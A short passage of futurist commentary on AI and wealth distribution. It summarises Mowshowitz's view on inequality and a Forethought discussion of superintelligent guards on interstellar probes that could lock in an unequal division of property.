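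If people care only about comfort, Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because owning a galaxy rather than a planet would hardly change daily life. But he accepts that people are often right to fear inequality, because wealth becomes power. A rich minority that controlled the machines could later take back the majority's income, and being rich by 2026 standards would not help the majority stop it.

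Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses a suggestion from *AI 2040* that every ship sent to another star should carry a superintelligent guard to stop its colony from seizing other people's property. The guard would have to prevent violations, because over such distances punishment would arrive too late. The guards could protect someone who owns one galaxy as well as someone who owns a thousand. But they could also make an unfair division almost impossible to change, in which case the people who wrote the guards' instructions would have more influence over the final distribution than any later voter or tax collector.
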